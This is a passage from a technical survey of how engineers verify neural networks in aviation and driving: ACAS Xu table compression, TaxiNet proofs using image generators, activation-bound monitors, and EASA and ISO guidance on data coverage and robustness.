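The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with 944 megabytes for the original. The original also stores scores, so Boniol and colleagues consider about 94 megabytes per table a fairer comparison. The diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than that, and they match the table at every grid point. A network takes about 0.5 megabytes per table, but Boniol and colleagues put the total at 65 megabytes or more once it has a safety net. On four small onboard computers, the diagrams also ran 25 to 70 times faster than the networks on average.

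The main drawback is that the diagrams don't store the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders. The diagrams therefore work with only one intruder. Christensen and colleagues' networks also learn only which advisory is best, so they probably have the same limitation.

### A complete specification and few inputs

Safety nets, rounding with stored corrections and decision diagrams all rely on a table that gives the right answer at every grid point. Proving selected properties requires only a rule for each, but a plausible rule can conflict with the table, and engineers then have to decide which is wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked Katz and colleagues' ten properties on the exact diagrams, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. Two of the four concern scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so those two could be checked only after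 being restated in terms of advisories. The other two forbid or require particular turns. Katz and colleagues had tested each of those on a single network, so the failures may be in situations they didn't test.

Even a perfect copy of the table wouldn't guarantee that aircraft avoid collisions, which depend on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, defined a collision as passing within 500 feet at the same altitude, and worked backwards from collisions to see whether an encounter could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. The original networks still allowed some collisions. Bak and Tran proved that a version that rounds positions, speeds and headings was safe, but only with tighter limits on the aircraft's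 own speed.

All of these methods for covering the whole input space also require a network with few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of grid points or boxes. Five inputs with 40 values each give about 100 million combinations. A 28-by-28-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ combinations even if each pixel can only be black or white, and nobody has a table with the correct label for each.

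## Camera systems for aircraft and cars

A camera system's images have thousands or millions of pixels, so engineers have no table of correct answers from which to build a safety net. They also can't find the inputs between two photographs by blending them. If a camera photographs a runway from 2 metres left of the centreline and then from 2 metres right of it, an even blend of the pictures shows two faint centrelines. The correct in-between picture, taken from the middle, shows a single line straight ahead. For cameras, "between" must therefore refer to physical conditions, such as position, light and weather. A gap is a range of conditions, between those in the training data, in which the system goes wrong. To prove there is no such gap, engineers need a way to turn conditions into images.

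### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for TaxiNet, a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. From the image of a camera on the right wing, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, which is the angle between its nose and the runway. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle:

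φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight along the runway steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line.

The images came from a flight simulator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that the engineers reduced them from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. Katz, Corso and colleagues recorded 10,000 images at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and random headings up to 30 degrees either way, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway.

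They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones. Training the two against each other improves both. This generator takes four numbers as input. Two are the position and the heading error, and the other two have no fixed meaning but account for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

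Most verifiers can't handle the type of generator that makes the best images, so Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 units, to copy the better one's output. They also tried training the simpler generator directly as a GAN, but it seemed to produce only views between the dashes.

Finally, they connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128, so a verifier can examine whole ranges of positions and headings, including those that no recorded image shows.

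### From single cells to the whole runway

The proof has to cover a series of decisions, because each steering angle affects what the camera sees next. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of positions and the range of headings into 128 bands each, which gives 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce from any position and heading in the cell and any values of the two extra numbers.
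3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Follow these steps from cell to cell and check whether any sequence leaves the runway.

Suppose one cell covers positions from 2.00 to 2.17 metres and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, and the verifier finds steering angles between −2.1 and −1.3 degrees. At the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft will be between 2.00 and 2.21 metres from the centreline one second later, with a heading between −2.1 and −0.8 degrees. The method assumes the aircraft could then be anywhere in any cell that overlaps this range. This overestimates how far the aircraft can stray, so a proof of safety is valid, but a failed proof is inconclusive.

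Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

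These properties don't require every estimate to be right. TaxiNet's position estimate can be off by half a metre without causing harm if the aircraft still returns to the centre. This partly makes up for the missing table, because engineers can specify where the aircraft must not go without specifying the correct answer for each image.

The proof covers many conditions for which there are no recorded images. If the cells span the same range as the recorded images, 10,000 random images leave about 54% of the 16,384 cells empty. For those cells, the proof relies on the generator to produce the correct image based on neighbouring ones.

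### What the generator leaves out

The main objection is that the guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues acknowledged this and measured how well the generator matches the recorded images. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can make. The generator trained to copy a better generator came closer to the training images than the one trained directly as a GAN. The copy's worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

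Because the comparison uses the training images, it doesn't test how well the generator fills in conditions between those in the images. It also can't show how the simulator differs from a real camera. All the images come from one short stretch of runway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work, so a wet runway at dusk might look unlike anything the generator produces.

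Even in the recorded conditions, few images match a generated one exactly. Because the generator has four inputs, its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. As in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, nearly all directions lead off that surface. Katz, Corso and colleagues mention earlier work in which sequences of pixel noise steered the aircraft off the runway. Their proof doesn't cover such noise, because the generator doesn't produce it. A network can therefore have no gaps across the physical conditions the proof covers and still be easy to fool with small changes to the pixels.

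A Lipschitz constant could extend the proof to images near the generated ones. Suppose TaxiNet's position estimate changes by at most L metres per unit of image distance, and every real image is within a distance d of a generated image for the same conditions. The estimates for the two images then differ by at most L·d metres. If L is 2 and d is 0.5, that is 1 metre, which changes the steering angle by up to 0.74 degrees. The verifier could widen the steering range in every cell by this amount, plus a similar allowance for the heading estimate. But the bound d would have to hold for every image the camera will take, and measurements on recorded images can't guarantee that.

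### Generators with physical inputs

The proof covers only values from −0.8 to 0.8 for the two extra numbers in TaxiNet's generator, because more extreme values often produced flawed images. But nobody can say which real conditions that range includes.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this with a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. The generator trains on simulated images, each stored with the conditions that produced it. A proof can then specify the range of conditions it covers. The conditions may also change freely from one image to the next, so the proof covers both gradual and sudden changes.

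Their generator also produced more accurate images than earlier generators did. On runway images that it hadn't been trained on, it scored 0.904 for structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The generator in the TaxiNet proof, which is about the same size, scored 0.849. Akinwande and colleagues didn't repeat that proof with the new generator.

Instead, they verified an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle. The table gives results for 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds.

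| Images | Verification by | Proved safe | Unsafe case found | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided turned out to be safe, so an undecided cell is weak evidence of a gap. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

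A cell counts as unsafe if the car fails to stop in even one case. Some of these failures may be unavoidable, however good the car's perception is. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The table doesn't separate unavoidable failures from errors by the camera network.

The only complete result is for the GAN's grey images, which were the least realistic. Their structural similarity to the simulator's images was 0.449, compared with 0.823 for the new generator's colour images. If the generated images are poor, even a result for every cell may still provide little evidence about a real car.

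More accurate networks can also be harder to prove safe. Akinwande and colleagues tried three networks for estimating the distance and spent about ten GPU-hours verifying each. A convolutional network had an average error of 0.38 metres, and they proved 120 cells safe. A large network based on attention, the mechanism in language models, had an average error of 0.17 metres, but they proved only 10 cells safe. The colour results in the table are for the convolutional network.

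Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators only on simulated images, and they state that there is no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera it replaces. Real camera images would test the match better, but a test on a finite set of images can't guarantee it either.

### Bounds on a network's internal values

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided the need for a generator by starting the proof inside the network. They studied a network from Audi that takes images of the road and computes the next point the car should drive to. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, and the network is too large to verify starting from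 the pixels.

Their method uses the units in one of the last layers, which summarise the image in far fewer numbers:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each unit in that layer.
2. Train a small additional network that reads these values and determines whether the road bends to the right.
3. Use a verifier to search for any combination of values within the recorded bounds for which the additional network reports a right-hand bend and the main network steers far to the left.
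4. In operation, check the values for every new image and give a warning if any of them is out of bounds.

For example, if a unit's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, a value of 0.8 triggers a warning. If the search in the third step finds nothing, the property holds for every image, recorded or not, that stays within the bounds and that the additional network classifies as a right-hand bend.

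Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved the property about steering far to the left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. The second step failed for some other conditions. When they trained the additional network to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than guessing, probably because the main network had already discarded that information.

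### Empty regions inside the bounds

The recorded bounds can enclose combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Suppose the layer has two units. Daytime images give both units values between 0 and 0.2, and night images give both units values between 0.8 and 1. The two values for any one image never differ by more than 0.1. The bounds then form a square from 0 to 1 in each direction, although most of it contains no data.

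Empty corners can make the proof fail. If the main network steers far to the left when the first unit is 1 and the second is 0, the verifier reports an error, even if no real image produces those values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that separate bounds for each unit were often too loose for this reason, so they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units. In the example, this reduces the square to a diagonal strip with 19% of its area.

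The strip still contains the point where both units are 0.5, which might correspond to images at dusk. All bounds of this kind describe a convex region, so they include every weighted average of the values recorded in training. The warning system therefore never reacts to an image whose values are such an average, and can only detect values outside the recorded range.

If the proof succeeds, a gap in the middle of the training data is harmless for the property in question, because the proof covers it too. The earlier layers are a greater danger, because the proof leaves them out. For example, if snow covers the road markings, the earlier layers might give a right-hand bend the same values as an ordinary left-hand bend. The main network would then steer left, and the additional network would detect no right-hand bend. All the values would be within the bounds, so nobody would get a warning.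 The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to this image.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues account for such misses by making the guarantee probabilistic. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend that the additional network fails to recognise, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. But γ depends on where and when people drive. The researchers' images came from one section of a German motorway, so an estimate of γ based on them might not hold on a mountain road.

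Other monitors can detect some empty regions between training examples. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that records which units are active for each training image and accepts a "comfort zone" of similar patterns. Suppose the training images produce only two patterns for four units, 1100 and 0011, and the comfort zone includes patterns that differ from these in one position. A new image with the pattern 0110 causes a warning because it differs from both in two positions. Separate bounds on each unit would allow the image if its values were no higher than in training. The method resembles Devos and colleagues' score for tree ensembles and has a similar weakness: a mislabelled image with a familiar pattern causes no warning.

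Engineers also need suitable data to set the size of the comfort zone. With only ordinary motorway images, they can measure how often a monitor gives false alarms, but not how often it misses something unfamiliar. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) therefore stress the importance of data from outside the intended operating conditions in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*.

### What aviation guidance asks about coverage

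The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses some of these concerns in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024 as guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation. EASA asks them to define the conditions in which the system will operate, called the operational design domain. For a camera, these can include the weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

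EASA then asks companies to check whether their data cover this domain. One suggested method is to divide the range of each condition into bands, so that the combinations form boxes, and count the examples in each box. Another is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for empty spaces, which may need more examples. Companies can use both methods to look for gaps before they train a network.

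The number of boxes grows quickly. Eight conditions with five bands each produce 390,625 boxes, so even ten images per box would require almost four million images. Data can also be missing when every box is full, because the boxes only reflect conditions that somebody thought to include. EASA points out that nobody can list every possible background in an image. According to EASA, MLEAP, a project in the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme, spent two years on methods for checking data and models. It concluded that judging whether a dataset is complete usually takes extensive expert work and has to be done case by case.

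The guidance also covers stability, in three separate objectives:

- Companies should analyse how the learning procedure responds to changes in the training data, including wrong labels.
- They should verify that the trained model remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain.
- They should verify the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the domain, and on adversarial inputs.

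EASA doesn't prescribe a robust radius, so companies set and justify their own limits. The disturbances they test should represent the operating conditions. The second objective applies to the whole domain, but EASA expects companies to meet it with test cases, which can leave gaps between the tested inputs. EASA considers formal methods promising for the third objective, but says they currently appear limited to small regions around individual inputs.

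Another objective asks for a limit on how much worse a model can perform in operation than on its training data. One formula in the guidance bounds the difference by

√( (D · ln(2N/D) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, D measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million examples, a δ of 0.05 and a D of 1,000, the error rate can rise by at most about 9 percentage points. With a D of 100,000, the bound is 55 points, which is useless in practice. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. Even a tight bound would only limit the average error, and the concentric spheres showed that rare errors can lie close to most inputs.

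The guidance also requires companies to plan for monitoring in operation, including detecting inputs from outside the domain. Monitoring the classifier's internal values could help with this, but it wouldn't replace data on the conditions between the training examples.

### Rules that are still changing

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026) and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the paper to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that work without a person present.

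The concept paper is guidance, but EASA is also preparing formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, the comment period closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

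The aviation industry is writing its own standard because existing ones aren't sufficient for systems whose behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. EUROCAE, the European standards body behind the ACAS Xu document, is developing the new standard with its American counterpart, SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983, although StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the SAE number as AS6983.

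EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard between August and mid-September 2025. In slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave a target of 31 December 2026.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the quality and completeness of data, verification methods, and the evidence manufacturers need to argue that a vehicle is safe. It is a "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue before it has enough agreement for a full international standard.
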